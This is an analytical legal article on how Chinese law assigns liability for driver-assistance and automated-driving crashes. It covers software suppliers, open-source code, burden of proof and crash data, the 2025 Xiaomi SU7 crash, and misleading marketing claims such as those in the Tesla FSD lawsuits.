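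The vehicle article does not divide responsibility into tiers, but other parts of the Opinions do name software developers. Under Article 2, courts should divide liability reasonably among developers, providers and users, taking into account how much control different kinds of AI model leave to each. The copyright rules separate the same groups. *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026) quotes Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who sees in those rules a system of tiered responsibility along the industry's supply chain.

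A supplier is still liable whenever the Civil Code makes it liable, because the vehicle article applies existing law. The joint-suit rule refers to the *vehicle's* producer or seller, but the general rule on defects refers only to "the producer or seller", which could include the producer of a faulty part. The official commentary's second step also allows for general tort law as well as product liability.

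### Is driving software a product?

A victim's best option is to treat the supplier as a producer, because producers are liable for defects even if they were careful. Article 2 of the Product Quality Law defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale. Neither that article nor the Civil Code's chapter on product liability mentions software. Dai and colleagues list applying product liability to disputes over AI and automated driving among the matters yet to be explored in Chinese policy.

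Hardware suppliers are easier to hold liable than software suppliers. A company that makes a faulty brake controller has made a product for sale, and the controller is still a product after a carmaker installs it. The same should be true of a driving computer delivered with its software already loaded. But if the supplier sends identical code to the carmaker's server, it can argue that it only licensed software or performed a service and never made a product. It would be odd for a pedestrian's rights to depend on how the supplier delivered the code.

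The AI-product article does not clearly settle whether a software supplier can be liable. In 法治日报, Sun Haoliang distinguishes physical AI products from generative AI, but driving code on its own fits neither category. It has no physical form until someone installs it, but it then controls a car. A supplier would argue that the AI product is the car and that the carmaker produced it. The victim would answer that the supplier wrote the code solely to run in a car.

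The victim seems to have the better argument, since the question about a physical carrier is meant to separate things that can injure people from things that only inform them. The Hangzhou court's reasons for refusing to call a chatbot a product also do not apply to driving software. Still, a judge would have to base an order to pay on Article 1202 of the Civil Code, and Chinese judgments that treat a supplier of driving software as a producer are hard to find.

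Even if code is a product, the supplier is liable only if the code itself is defective. Suppose a supplier designs its software for a camera that detects obstacles at 200 metres, but the carmaker fits a cheaper one that detects them at 120. The car brakes too late and hits a stationary van. The car is defective, but the software may have worked exactly as the supplier promised. The victim can still sue the carmaker, which is liable for the whole car, but may have no claim against the supplier.

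### When the supplier's name is on the car

A supplier that puts its own brand on a car takes a greater risk of liability. In 2002 Beijing's high court asked the Supreme People's Court about a claim against General Motors. The Supreme People's Court replied that any company that presents itself as a product's maker by putting its name, trademark or other identifying sign on it counts as the producer. The reply is a judicial interpretation, which the court updated in 2020 to fit the Civil Code, so judges can base an order directly on it, which they can't do with the Opinions.

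The difficulty is deciding what people would take the brand to mean. A small badge with the supplier's name and the words "driving system" identifies the supplier as the maker of the system, much as a sticker on a laptop identifies the maker of the processor. Few buyers would think the supplier built the car. The victim can therefore rely on the badge only if the system counts as a product in its own right. If the supplier's brand is the most prominent name on the car, a court could more easily treat the supplier as the producer of the whole vehicle.

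Huawei has been careful about how its name is used on cars. In 2023, after advertisements for the AITO brand put Huawei's name beside the car's own, the company restricted the use of its name on car exteriors and in car marketing, and repeated that it does not make cars.

Advertising alone is a weaker basis, because the 2002 reply requires the sign to be on the product. The vehicle article's rule on misleading claims, as quoted by 央视新闻, covers only the vehicle's producers and sellers, so it does not apply to a supplier that is neither. But a supplier that sells the car directly to the customer, for example through its own shops, is a seller, and a victim can claim from it under Article 1203 without showing who wrote the software.

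### Suing the supplier for carelessness

If a court decides that software alone is not a product, the victim can still sue the supplier under the general fault rule that Article 3 of the Opinions applies to AI. The victim needs no contract with the supplier but, as Zhao explains, generally must prove fault. Article 3's list of considerations suits a software company well because it includes developers' efforts to prevent harm.

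Suppose a supplier's simulations show that its software missed overturned lorries in 40 of 1,000 runs. An engineer asks for a month to fix the problem, but the company releases the software on schedule. If a car using the software then hits an overturned lorry, the victim has a strong case against the supplier. If the supplier had instead run sensible tests and found no problem, the claim would probably fail even though its code caused the crash. The carmaker would still be liable for the defect, even if it had done no testing of its own.

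The victim also has to learn about the 40 failures, and the supplier has the records. The vehicle article's data rule may help, because it applies to anyone who controls the data. A supplier that stores driving records could have to produce them even if it isn't a defendant in the case.

Article 2's emphasis on control gives courts a reason to expect a lot from specialised suppliers. A company that writes closed software only for driving, updates it remotely and receives data from the cars knows how people use its product and can change it. By contrast, the developer of a general image-recognition model may not know that a carmaker has adapted it for braking.

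Adding the supplier as a defendant could reduce the amount the victim recovers. Suppose a court attributes 60% of a 1 million yuan loss to the driver and 40% to faulty software. If the victim sues only the driver and the carmaker, the carmaker owes 400,000 yuan. If the victim also sues the supplier, a court applying Article 1172 mechanically might divide that sum and order the carmaker and the supplier to pay 200,000 yuan each. If the supplier had no money, the victim would lose 200,000 yuan.

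A better reading is that the carmaker still owes the full 400,000, because Article 1202 makes it liable for defects in its car whether or not it made the faulty part. The supplier would also owe the same 400,000, but the victim could collect it only once.

### Free open-source code

Driving software often contains open-source code, which anyone may copy and modify under a public licence. A separate article of the Opinions, apparently Article 13, sets two rules for such code. Under the general rule, courts weigh the type of licence, its restrictions, the safety measures and the amount of disclosure, and give developers and providers "appropriate" relief from liability. The more specific rule covers those who give away some of the code modules needed to develop AI software. If they publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks, a court may find them not liable for harm caused by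 someone else's use of a module.

According to the official commentary, which 安 reports in the article on intellectual property, free providers should owe a lower duty of care because they earn nothing from licensing and usually cannot control what later users do with the code. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, similarly told 光明网 that the listed factors help courts decide whether the developer took reasonable care.

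The article may not apply to road accidents. The court placed it in the part on intellectual property, and *People's Court Daily* (人民法院报) describes it under that heading. But the Chinese term for the harm, *qinquan* (侵权), covers bodily injury as well as copyright infringement, so the wording does not exclude road accidents.

If the article does apply, it would suit the developer of a free library for recognising traffic signs. A complete driving platform, such as Apollo, which Baidu first released as open source in 2017, would be a harder case because the specific rule covers only "some" modules. A company that gives away its code but charges carmakers to adapt it would also struggle to argue that it earns nothing and has no control.

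The rule does not protect a carmaker that builds someone else's free code into a car it sells, because product liability comes from a statute and the Opinions cannot create an exception to it. For the same reason, the rule gives the code's author only limited protection. It can defeat a claim that the author was careless, but a lower duty of care would be irrelevant if a court decided that the code was a product and the author its producer. The author would then need a different argument, such as that code given away for free was not made "for sale".

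The lawyer You Yunting doubts that the main Chinese open models disclose enough to qualify. You Yunting found that the licences for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 had short disclaimers that didn't describe functions or safety risks, and that the longer licence for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B didn't describe them either. The lawyer recommends that developers state the intended uses, known technical limits, safety risks and prohibited uses, and provide a way to report flaws.

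You's reading may be too strict because it looks only at licences. The article requires a public explanation but does not say where it must appear, so a developer could put it in the technical documentation. You is right, though, that a disclaimer does not count as disclosure. A carmaker can learn what to check from a note that nobody has tested the code at night, but not from "use at your own risk". Even with good disclosure, the result is uncertain because the court "may" grant relief but does not have to. Fang Jianzhong, in 光明日报, lists the limits of the exemption for open and closed models among the points that need more workable rules.

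### Recourse after the carmaker has paid

In most cases the victim will probably sue the carmaker, and the supplier will pay only if the carmaker then recovers the money from it. Under Article 1204 of the Civil Code, producers and sellers who have compensated a victim can recover the money from a third party whose fault made the product defective. The article lists carriers and warehouse operators only as examples, so a court could include a software supplier. But the carmaker has to prove that the supplier was at fault, even though the victim can recover from the carmaker without proving fault.

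The supply contract is usually more useful. It can require the supplier to reimburse the carmaker for any accident the software causes, even if the supplier was not careless, but it can also cap how much the supplier pays. If a carmaker pays 10 million yuan to the victims of a braking fault and the contract caps the supplier's liability at 4 million, the carmaker bears the other 6 million unless it can defeat the cap. Article 506 of the Civil Code helps if the supplier acted intentionally or with gross negligence, because a clause cannot exclude liability for property loss caused in those ways.

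The contract, including its cap, does not bind the pedestrian, who never signed it. A victim with a valid claim against the supplier can therefore recover more from it than the carmaker could.

### One defendant or two

It makes sense to make the carmaker the main defendant, because it chose the parts, approved the finished car and can negotiate with suppliers about who bears the cost. An injured pedestrian should not have to find out whether the fault was in the camera, the code or the way the two worked together. If victims had to sue several companies, each company would hire experts to blame the others, and the case would take longer.

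The arrangement works badly when the carmaker is financially weak. WM Motor, for example, had sold roughly 100,000 electric cars before it entered court-supervised restructuring in 2023. If an insolvent carmaker owes a pedestrian 400,000 yuan and can pay a tenth of its debts, the pedestrian gets 40,000 yuan. Under minutes that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2018, claims for bodily injury can rank ahead of ordinary property claims, but secured lenders still come first. A dealer is also liable as a seller, which helps if the dealer is independent, but many newer electric-car companies sell through their own subsidiaries, which may fail with the parent.

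If the carmaker is insolvent, the supplier could avoid paying altogether. The carmaker can recover from the supplier under Article 1204 only after compensating the victim, so a carmaker that cannot pay the victim has nothing to recover under that article. If the supply contract requires the supplier to pay anyway, the money may be shared among all the carmaker's creditors.

Prevention is another reason to let victims sue suppliers. A supplier that sells the same software to five brands can correct a fault in all of them, while each carmaker sees only its own crashes. Calabresi argued for charging whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply, which is therefore often the supplier. Carmakers can use their contracts to pass on some of the incentive to prevent accidents, but a small carmaker that depends on a dominant supplier may have to accept a low cap on the supplier's liability. 刘 reports that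 Ji Xuehong told National Business Daily that responsibility would spread to driving-system suppliers as Level 3 and Level 4 cars arrive. That is a forecast, and existing law gives victims no certain way to hold suppliers liable.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets victims claim against both the carmaker and the software supplier. It expressly counts software as a product, however the supplier delivers it. If defective software built into a car under the carmaker's control makes the car defective, both companies are jointly liable, so the pedestrian in the example could collect the full 400,000 yuan from the supplier. The supplier has a defence if the fault lay in the carmaker's design or instructions, as it might with the cheaper camera.

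The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. A carmaker that puts such code in its cars remains liable for it. The Chinese rule is less predictable, because it depends on disclosure and the judge's discretion. Unlike Chinese law, the directive also protects small software companies by letting a carmaker waive by contract its recourse against them, though the victim can still sue them.

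The directive takes effect on 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write its rules into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a member state is late, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. They have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows. Cars already on the market stay under the older rules, based on a 1985 directive that does not mention software.

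## Who must prove what caused the crash

A claim against a carmaker or a software supplier often depends on what happened inside the car in the seconds before the crash, and the company usually holds the records. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the loss and the causal link between them. The loss is usually easy to prove with hospital bills and payslips.

The producer must prove any defence it raises under Article 41 of the Product Quality Law, for instance that nobody could have discovered the defect when the car went on sale. It must also prove that the claimant was careless if it wants the court to reduce the award for that reason. Both requirements follow from a general rule of Chinese civil procedure that whoever relies on a fact must prove it, normally to a standard of high probability.

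The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a car using driver assistance runs into a stationary van. After hearing the experts, the judge thinks it equally likely that the software failed to respond to the van and that the driver overrode the brakes by pressing the accelerator. The claim against the carmaker fails because the claimant has not met the burden of proof.

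The difficult step for a claimant is proving that a defect contributed to the crash at all. A claimant who proves this, but not how much the defect contributed, can still rely on the equal split of liability in Article 1172 of the Civil Code.

A pedestrian can skip that step if the driver's insurance covers the whole loss, but an injured driver usually can't.

### Why claimants can rarely prove a defect alone

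To explain why a car failed to brake, an expert needs to know what its sensors detected, how the software classified the object, what command it sent to the brakes and when it warned the driver. Inspecting the wreck may reveal none of this, because the records are either in the car's computers, which may be unreadable without the carmaker's tools, or on the carmaker's servers.

Sun Haoliang makes the same point about AI disputes generally in 法治日报. Sun writes that because providers hold the operating logs, legal rights would become meaningless if courts kept strictly to traditional methods of proof. In a commentary on the Opinions, Zhou Qian writes that without data, the owner says the car was driving itself, the carmaker says the driver failed to take over, and the insurer has no standard for settling the claim.

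Expert evidence also costs money, and under the Supreme People's Court's rules on civil evidence, a party with the burden of proof can lose on a point if it fails to request a necessary expert examination or fails to pay the fee in advance. Even if the party pays, the examiner can establish little from a burnt-out car without logs.

### What a court can demand under the data rule

The vehicle article's data rule addresses this shortage of information by letting a court demand true and complete event records and other data needed to establish the facts, but only "within the necessary scope" (在必要范围内), as 安 quotes it.

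For a braking failure, the necessary scope would presumably include the system's logs, its warnings and any stored camera images from the minutes before the crash. It would not normally include a year of the owner's journeys. Records of similar failures in other cars are a harder case. They could help show a general weakness in the software, but a carmaker could object that the rule concerns the cause of one accident.

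The words "true and complete" should stop a company from submitting only a one-page summary of the moments that favor it. But the rule sets no deadline or format and has no penalty of its own, and the court "may" request the data but does not have to.

When a court orders a carmaker to disclose data, the burden of proof stays with the claimant, who must use the records to prove a defect and causation. If the records are complete and the cause remains unclear, the claimant loses.

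The Opinions' copyright rules support this reading because they require more of the company being sued. Li Jian, the judge who heads the court's intellectual property division, said at the launch that a copyright owner must first show that an AI service generated the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work, Beijing Youth Daily reported. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of its training data, its training process and how the model operates. The court therefore knew how to require a company to produce such evidence, but it wrote no similar rule for carmakers.

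The data rule lets courts demand driving records but gives victims no right to download them. CCTV Finance therefore overstated the change when it announced the rule under a heading that described key data as "no longer locked". Courts could already collect evidence that a party could not obtain for objective reasons. The rule adds a clear statement that courts should be prepared to demand driving records, which will help claimants whose judges were hesitant to do so.

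### When data are withheld, altered or missing

The data rule has no penalty for a company that refuses to comply. But under the Supreme People's Court's 2019 evidence rules, if a party controls evidence and refuses without good reason to produce it, a court may accept the other side's claim that its contents are unfavourable to that party. Sun writes that the Opinions' own procedural part applies this principle, known as adverse inference, to electronic data.

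How much the court may infer depends on what the carmaker did. Suppose a claimant says that a log would show no warning before the collision. If the carmaker merely refuses to produce the log, the court may accept that the log shows no warning, but the claimant might still have to prove that a warning would have prevented the crash. If the carmaker destroyed the log to obstruct the case, the court may accept as true the fact the claimant wanted to prove with the log.

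Altering evidence can also lead to a fine or, in serious cases, prosecution. A court can fine a company at most 1 million yuan, which is small compared with the cost of a recall. The risk of losing the disputed point, and perhaps similar cases later, probably deters companies more than the fine.

Judges at the Beijing Financial Court analyzed a related simulated case in an October 2026 interview with China National Radio. The owner of a Level 2 car had insurance that paid up to 4 million yuan instead of 2 million if driver assistance was active during an accident. A friend crashed the car. The insurer could not tell from the cloud data whether driver assistance had been on, and the owner refused to hand over the dashcam video.

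The judges would require the friend to prove the accident, the loss and the insurance contract, and to offer some initial evidence that the system was active. The friend could then ask the court to order the carmaker to produce the decisive data. If the carmaker refused without good reason, or if the data were altered, incomplete or had unexplained gaps, the court would make a finding against it. But if the main obstacle was the owner or driver refusing to provide the video without good reason, the claim to the higher limit would fail.

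The owner's privacy complicates this. The judges would grade the data by sensitivity, since a car's speed and operating state usually identify nobody, while sound and video from inside the car are sensitive personal information that needs separate consent. In their view, an owner who refused that consent would not be in breach of contract. The claimant could still lose 2 million yuan of cover because of the owner's refusal.

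The case was about insurance, but the method would suit a defect claim. The claimant has to prove little at first, and whoever caused data to be missing bears the consequences. Data lost in a fire should not count against a carmaker that had stored everything properly. An inference against the company is much easier to justify if it kept the data on a server and deleted them after hearing about the crash.

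Even complete data need interpretation, and Sun lists several people who can help with this under the Opinions. Court-appointed examiners give an opinion that serves as evidence, and expert assistants help a party question it. Technical investigators, whom Chinese courts have used mainly in patent and software cases, advise the judges. Under the Opinions, evidence stored on a blockchain is only as reliable as the data that went into it. If a carmaker puts a crash log on a blockchain two days after an accident, it can show that nobody has changed the log since, but it cannot rule out changes made during those two days.

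### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire. All three young women in the car died. Xiaomi gave driving data to the police on 31 March and published its own timeline the next day.

| Time | Event, according to Xiaomi |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance comes on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction warning |
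| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel is slightly to the right and the brake pedal is at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

Xiaomi put the last confirmed speed before impact at about 97 km/h.

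The driver therefore had roughly two to four seconds between the obstacle warning and the collision. At 116 km/h, the barrier was perhaps 60 to 120 metres away when the warning came. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 120 metres to stop from that speed, so anyone who relied on the warning probably could not have stopped in time. That would support a claim that the system warned too late. Xiaomi could answer that an attentive driver should have noticed the roadworks before the warning.

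The timeline omits much of what a court would want to know, including when the cameras first detected the barrier and how the software classified it. It shows no driver warnings in the seven and a half minutes before the obstacle alert, which could mean that the driver was paying attention or that the monitor failed to detect that she wasn't. The times are in whole seconds, so the gap between the alert and the takeover could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two seconds. If it was almost zero, she had probably seen the barrier for herself.

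Other disputes had little to do with driver assistance. A victim's relatives said the doors had locked and trapped the women in the fire. Xiaomi replied that it had not had access to the wreck and could not say whether the doors would open. If the women survived the impact but could not get out, a defect in the doors might have caused their deaths even if the driving system worked as designed.

No official finding on the cause or judgment in a compensation case seems to be public. Xiaomi's recall of the same model in September 2025 is evidence of a weakness in the system, but it did not establish what happened in Anhui. The public still depends mainly on the account given by Xiaomi, which would have to pay if its car was defective. That account may well be accurate, but the families would need the underlying records to test it, and a court could now demand those records under the data rule.

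### When the system switches off just before impact

The Xiaomi timeline also fits a pattern that makes Chinese drivers suspicious, in which driver assistance is on for most of a journey but off at impact. Xiaomi says the driver turned it off by taking over. In other crashes, the system switches itself off when it reaches its limits, or hands control to a separate emergency-braking function.

None of these is necessarily a trick. A system that kept steering against a driver trying to avoid a barrier would be dangerous. But a company that reports only the state of the system at impact can make driver assistance seem unrelated to the crash.

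In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. On average, Autopilot switched off less than a second before impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. The driver should have reacted long before Autopilot switched off, but Autopilot had also been steering towards the obstacle for most of that time.

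The agency makes companies report serious crashes if driver assistance was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts in the statistics if the system turns off at the last second. Having to report a crash does not by itself make the company liable for it, since a driver might switch the system off and then cause an accident 20 seconds later.

Chinese press claims that the Opinions end last-second blame-shifting therefore need careful reading. Despite its bold headline, 刘's report for National Business Daily says only that the Opinions "may" end the practice, which is closer to the truth. A court can use the event records to examine what the system did before the impact.

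But the claimant still has to identify a defect in that earlier period. For example, the system might treat a stationary lorry as part of the road for six seconds, then recognise it and hand over one second before impact. The useful evidence is the log of the first six seconds, because the failure began before the handover. If the log instead shows that the driver switched the system off and then swerved into the lorry, the carmaker has a good defence that the system was off.

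The exact second when the system disengages could matter more under the draft traffic law. 刘 reports that the draft would make carmakers answer for traffic violations that occur while automated driving is active. Unless the final law covers violations that occur soon after disengagement, a company could argue that its system had stopped driving just before the violation.

### What cars have to record

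A court can order a company to produce data only if the data exist, so the effect of the data rule depends on what cars store. China has several sets of recording rules, and the most detailed ones apply to the fewest cars.

The basic standard is GB 39732-2020, which has applied to new passenger-car models since 2022. It requires an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed, braking and seat-belt use when the car detects a collision. The recorder covers about five seconds before impact. That would include the obstacle warning in the Xiaomi crash but not the warning to hold the wheel. Such recorders do not save camera footage.

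GB 44497-2024, in force since 1 January 2026, is more useful for disputes about who was driving. It requires cars with automated driving to record when the system turned on and off, when it issued a takeover request and what happened around a collision. But the standard covers only Level 3 and above, so it does not help in most current disputes, which involve Level 2 cars. The industry ministry's 2025 draft of the driver-assistance standard also proposed recording requirements for Level 2. The final standard, GB 47955-2026, does not take effect until January 2027, and millions of older cars will remain on the road.

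Test vehicles have the strictest rules. Zhou notes that the national rules on road testing and demonstration projects require companies to monitor these vehicles online and keep operating data from before an accident. The data must cover at least the 90 seconds before the accident, including video from inside and outside the vehicle, and the company must keep them for at least a year. The victim of an accident involving a test robotaxi may therefore have much better evidence than the driver of an ordinary family car.

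Mandatory recording also makes adverse inferences easier to draw. If a standard requires a car to log takeover requests and the log contains none, the company has to say either that the system made no request or that the recorder failed. A missing log shows very little when no rule required the car to keep one.

### Ji Xuehong's proposal

Before the Opinions came out, Ji Xuehong proposed giving more of the burden of proof to the better-informed party, which is usually the carmaker. Ji did not think this would always hurt carmakers, because they could use their data to prove a driver's mistakes.

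The data rule does only part of what Ji wants. It gives the claimant more information, but the claimant still bears the risk of an unclear result. Suppose the full log shows that the radar detected a cyclist but the software did not apply the brakes, and the experts cannot agree why. Under current law, the claimant loses unless the judge finds that a defect was highly probable. The carmaker would lose instead if it had to prove that its car was not defective.

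The legal objection to making carmakers prove that their cars had no defect is that existing law makes the claimant prove the defect, and the Opinions, as Zhao notes, create no new law. There is also a practical objection. A carmaker can show that a brake hose had no crack, but it may be impossible to show that a large neural network had no unreasonable weakness, so carmakers could end up paying for crashes that their software did not cause. Drivers also know things that carmakers don't, such as whether they had slept the night before.

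China has tried something similar in medicine. From 2002, the Supreme People's Court's evidence rules required hospitals to prove that they had not been careless and had not caused a patient's injury. Doctors complained that this led them to order unnecessary tests to protect themselves, and the 2010 tort law dropped it as a general requirement. The law now presumes that a hospital was at fault if, among other things, it hides, loses, forges or destroys medical records.

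A similar rule for cars would be a sensible compromise. A carmaker would have to prove that the car was not defective if it had lost or altered the records, but not if it had kept and disclosed good ones. This would be firmer than the present inference, which a judge may decline to draw. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive goes a little further. It requires courts to presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The company can rebut either presumption. In China, only the legislature could create a general presumption of this kind, and it could do so in the draft traffic law.

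## Misleading claims about what the car can do

The advertising rule in the vehicle article makes producers and sellers liable to consumers for false or misleading claims about a car. A buyer who sues under it does not have to prove what caused a crash, or even that there was one, because the harm can be that the buyer paid for something the car cannot do.

Product liability depends on whether the car is unsafe. Suppose a company advertises that a car can park itself anywhere, but it can park itself only in marked bays. If the car is safe, the buyer has an advertising claim but no product claim. An injured pedestrian may have a product claim but cannot use the advertising rule, because it protects only consumers. Consumer law covers people who buy for everyday personal needs, so a company that buys fifty cars for its sales staff would have to rely on contract law.

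### What a buyer can recover

What a buyer gets under the advertising rule depends mainly on whether there was fraud.

If a seller deceives a buyer, the buyer can ask a court to cancel the sale under Article 148 of the Civil Code. Article 157 then requires the buyer to return the car and the seller to refund the price. Article 55 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law adds punitive damages of three times the price.

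The buyer of a 200,000-yuan car would return it and receive 200,000 yuan plus another 600,000, or 800,000 in total. A court might deduct an amount for the buyer's use of the car. If the fraud concerned only a driving package that cost 20,000 yuan, the buyer would receive 80,000. Because Article 55 fixes the multiple at three, the parties have most to gain from arguing about which price to multiply. To get three times the price of the whole car, a buyer would probably have to show that the driving function was the reason for buying it.

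Fraud is hard to prove, partly because the evidence must exclude reasonable doubt, a higher standard than civil courts normally require. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 interpretation of the Civil Code's general part defines fraud as deliberately stating something false, or deliberately concealing something one has a duty to disclose, so that the other person acts on a mistaken belief. A buyer would have a strong case if the company's own tests showed that a function failed on unmarked roads but its launch presentation said the function worked on every road. If the company had made the same claim by carelessly relying on tests from one city, the claim would be misleading but might not be fraud.

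Market regulators use a looser test. Their rules on penalties for infringing consumers' rights treat misleading publicity as a form of fraud. A buyer can cite those rules, but a civil court does not have to follow them when deciding whether to award triple damages.

Even without fraud, a buyer can ask for a repair or a lower price under Article 582 of the Civil Code. Article 23 of the consumer law requires a business to supply goods of the quality that its advertising describes. If a 20,000-yuan function works on only half the roads in the advertisement, a court might take 10,000 yuan off the price. Article 23 also puts the burden of proof on the business when a buyer finds a fault in a motor vehicle within six months. This helps a buyer show that a function does not work, but it does not help show that the company lied about it.

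An advertisement can mislead even if every sentence is true. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2022 interpretation on unfair competition, one-sided claims and ambiguous wording are misleading if they deceive the public, and judges must consider how much attention ordinary people pay. 瞰见Lab's *卖车时叫“智能驾驶”，出事后为什么只剩“辅助驾驶”？* (2026) describes a typical supplier's website, which has "intelligent driving" in huge letters at the top and a statement at the bottom that the system only assists. Most buyers would read the statement at the bottom less carefully.

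If an independent dealer repeats a carmaker's lie, Article 149 of the Civil Code lets the buyer cancel the purchase only if the dealer knew or should have known of the fraud. The advertising rule names producers as well as sellers, so the buyer can sue the carmaker directly. But the carmaker could argue that Article 55 applies only to the business that sold the car. Carmakers that sell through their own shops cannot easily make that argument.

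### Buyers who have sued

Chinese judgments that award triple damages over an advertised driving function are hard to find. The Huaihua buyer relied on marketing claims about emergency braking, but won because the court found the car defective.

A pending case in Beijing tests the fraud rules more directly. According to Internet Info Agency's *Ten Chinese Tesla Owners Sue Over Alleged False Advertising of FSD* (2026), the Daxing District People's Court heard the owners' claims in May 2026. They argue that Tesla sold them "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) knowing that Chinese regulators had not approved it and that it could not perform its core functions. Some paid 56,000 to 64,000 yuan for it as early as 2019. Tesla later released the system in China under a name that describes it as driving assistance, and it does not run on cars with older HW3.0 hardware. Tesla responds that it has delivered the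 functions at least in part and is still developing others. No judgment seems to be public.

Nine of the owners want a refund and triple damages for the package, and the tenth wants them for the whole car. At the prices above, each package claim is worth 224,000 to 256,000 yuan. If all nine paid similar prices, their claims total 2.0 to 2.3 million of the 3.95 million yuan in dispute, which leaves 1.6 to 1.9 million for the tenth owner.

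The earliest buyers may be too late to cancel their purchases. Under Article 152 of the Civil Code, the right to cancel for fraud expires one year after the buyer learns of the fraud or five years after the sale, whichever comes first. Someone who bought in 2019 and sued after 2024 could no longer cancel, although the five-year limit does not apply to punitive damages.

A similar claim failed in South Korea. IT之家's *买了FSD却不能用，韩国89名车主起诉特斯拉遭法院驳回* (2026) reports that 89 owners sued Tesla for up to 9 million won (about 45,000 yuan) each because they could not use all of FSD. The Seoul Central District Court dismissed the suit in October 2026, holding that Tesla had to deliver only what was technically possible and what regulators allowed. It also held that the owners had already received some of the functions and had bought the package knowing it had no fixed delivery date. The owners' lawyer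 objected that the cars could not run FSD properly without new cameras and other hardware, and that buyers should not suffer because a seller failed to get approval.

Tesla can use some of that reasoning in Beijing, but it does not resolve the fraud claim there. The Korean court considered whether Tesla was late because the owners had sued for breach of contract. In the Beijing case, where the owners allege fraud, the court has to consider what Tesla knew when they paid. A company that set no deadline can take longer than expected in good faith, but the lack of a deadline does not excuse it if it knew the car's hardware would never run the function.

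In 2022, a court in Munich, Germany, ordered Tesla to repay a buyer most of the 112,000 euros she had paid for a Model X, after an expert found that its Autopilot did not reliably recognise obstacles and sometimes braked for no reason. Tesla argued that it had not designed Autopilot for city streets. The court answered that repeatedly switching it on and off would distract drivers. Her case was easier to prove than a complaint about a feature that was never delivered, because Autopilot was in the car and could be tested.

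In Chinese cases about other faults, the buyer's compensation has depended heavily on whether the court found fraud. In 2020 the Daxing court found that Tesla had deceived the buyer of a used Model S by describing it as free of major accidents, although a repairer had cut and welded its body. The court awarded a refund of 379,700 yuan and three times as much in punitive damages. 快科技's *花50万买二手车发现遭调表涉水* (2026) reports that in a recent case before the same court, the buyer of a used car with water damage and a false mileage reading got a refund but no triple damages.

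The Supreme People's Court interpreted fraud narrowly in a 2018 case about a 5.5-million-yuan Bentley. The dealer had not told the buyer that it had polished out a paint blemish and replaced a window blind. A lower court awarded a refund and 16.5 million yuan in punitive damages. The Supreme People's Court reduced the award to 110,000 yuan because the repairs were minor and the dealer had not deliberately hidden them. A buyer misled about whether a car can drive itself has a much better argument that the information was important, but still has to prove intent to deceive.

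### What companies may call their systems

Regulators had begun to restrict the words carmakers could use before the Opinions. On 16 April 2025, about two weeks after the fatal Xiaomi crash, the industry ministry told carmakers to make the limits of their systems clear and not to exaggerate what the systems could do. 瞰见Lab reports that by early May, some Li Auto, Xiaomi, NIO, Avatr and XPeng showrooms had replaced "intelligent driving" with "assisted driving".

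In August 2025 the market regulator and the ministry published a draft notice that went further by prohibiting names or marketing that suggest a driver can treat combined driver assistance as automated driving. This test is sensible because it depends on what drivers are likely to do, and a company cannot avoid it by inventing a new word.

The penalties come mainly from advertising law. The blog post *智驾宣传迎最严红线* (星辰失控者, 2026) reports that a research centre of the public security ministry warned in April 2025 that selling a Level 2 car as "automated driving" could be false advertising under Article 28 of the Advertising Law. The post puts the fine at five to ten times the cost of the advertising, but that range applies to serious or repeated cases. The ordinary range is three to five times, so a campaign that cost 10 million yuan could bring a fine of 30 to 50 million. In the worst cases,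 the people responsible could face up to two years in prison under Article 222 of the Criminal Law.

No rule lists every forbidden word, but 刘 says the advertising rule could cover "high-level intelligent driving" and "quasi-L3". "Quasi-L3" is easier to challenge because Level 3 has a definition that a Level 2 car does not meet. "High-level intelligent driving" has no fixed meaning, so a court would have to look at the rest of the advertisement. The phrase would be harder to defend beside a video of a driver reading than beside a clear statement that the driver must watch the road.

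Companies have continued to exaggerate what their cars can do. In November 2026, a speaker at a car launch said that Level 3 had arrived and that people could sleep while driving. *智驾宣传莫越安全红线* (吴, 2026) reports that a correction soon followed, stating that the cars on sale offered only Level 2 and that drivers could not sleep. Even at Level 3, someone must be awake to take over. The correction may protect the company against complaints from later buyers, but someone who ordered the car before seeing the correction could still complain.

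The draft traffic law would add a rule for automated cars. As 安 quotes it, producers, importers and anyone acting for them must truthfully disclose the system's design operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances it is designed for. They may not describe or advertise the car in a way that goes beyond those conditions. For example, a company could not show a Level 3 system driving at 100 kilometres an hour in heavy rain if it designed the system for expressway traffic jams below 60.

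This is easier to enforce than a ban on exaggeration, because an official can compare the advertisement with the conditions on file. But the clause covers only automated cars, and the most common problem is makers advertising Level 2 cars as if they were automated. Unless legislators widen the clause, general advertising and consumer law will have to deal with those claims. 第一财经's *智驾事故反复出现，暴露了什么？* (2026) proposes a broader rule, under which a company could advertise a function at 120 kilometres an hour only if it had given regulators test data for that speed. This rule would work just as well for driver assistance.

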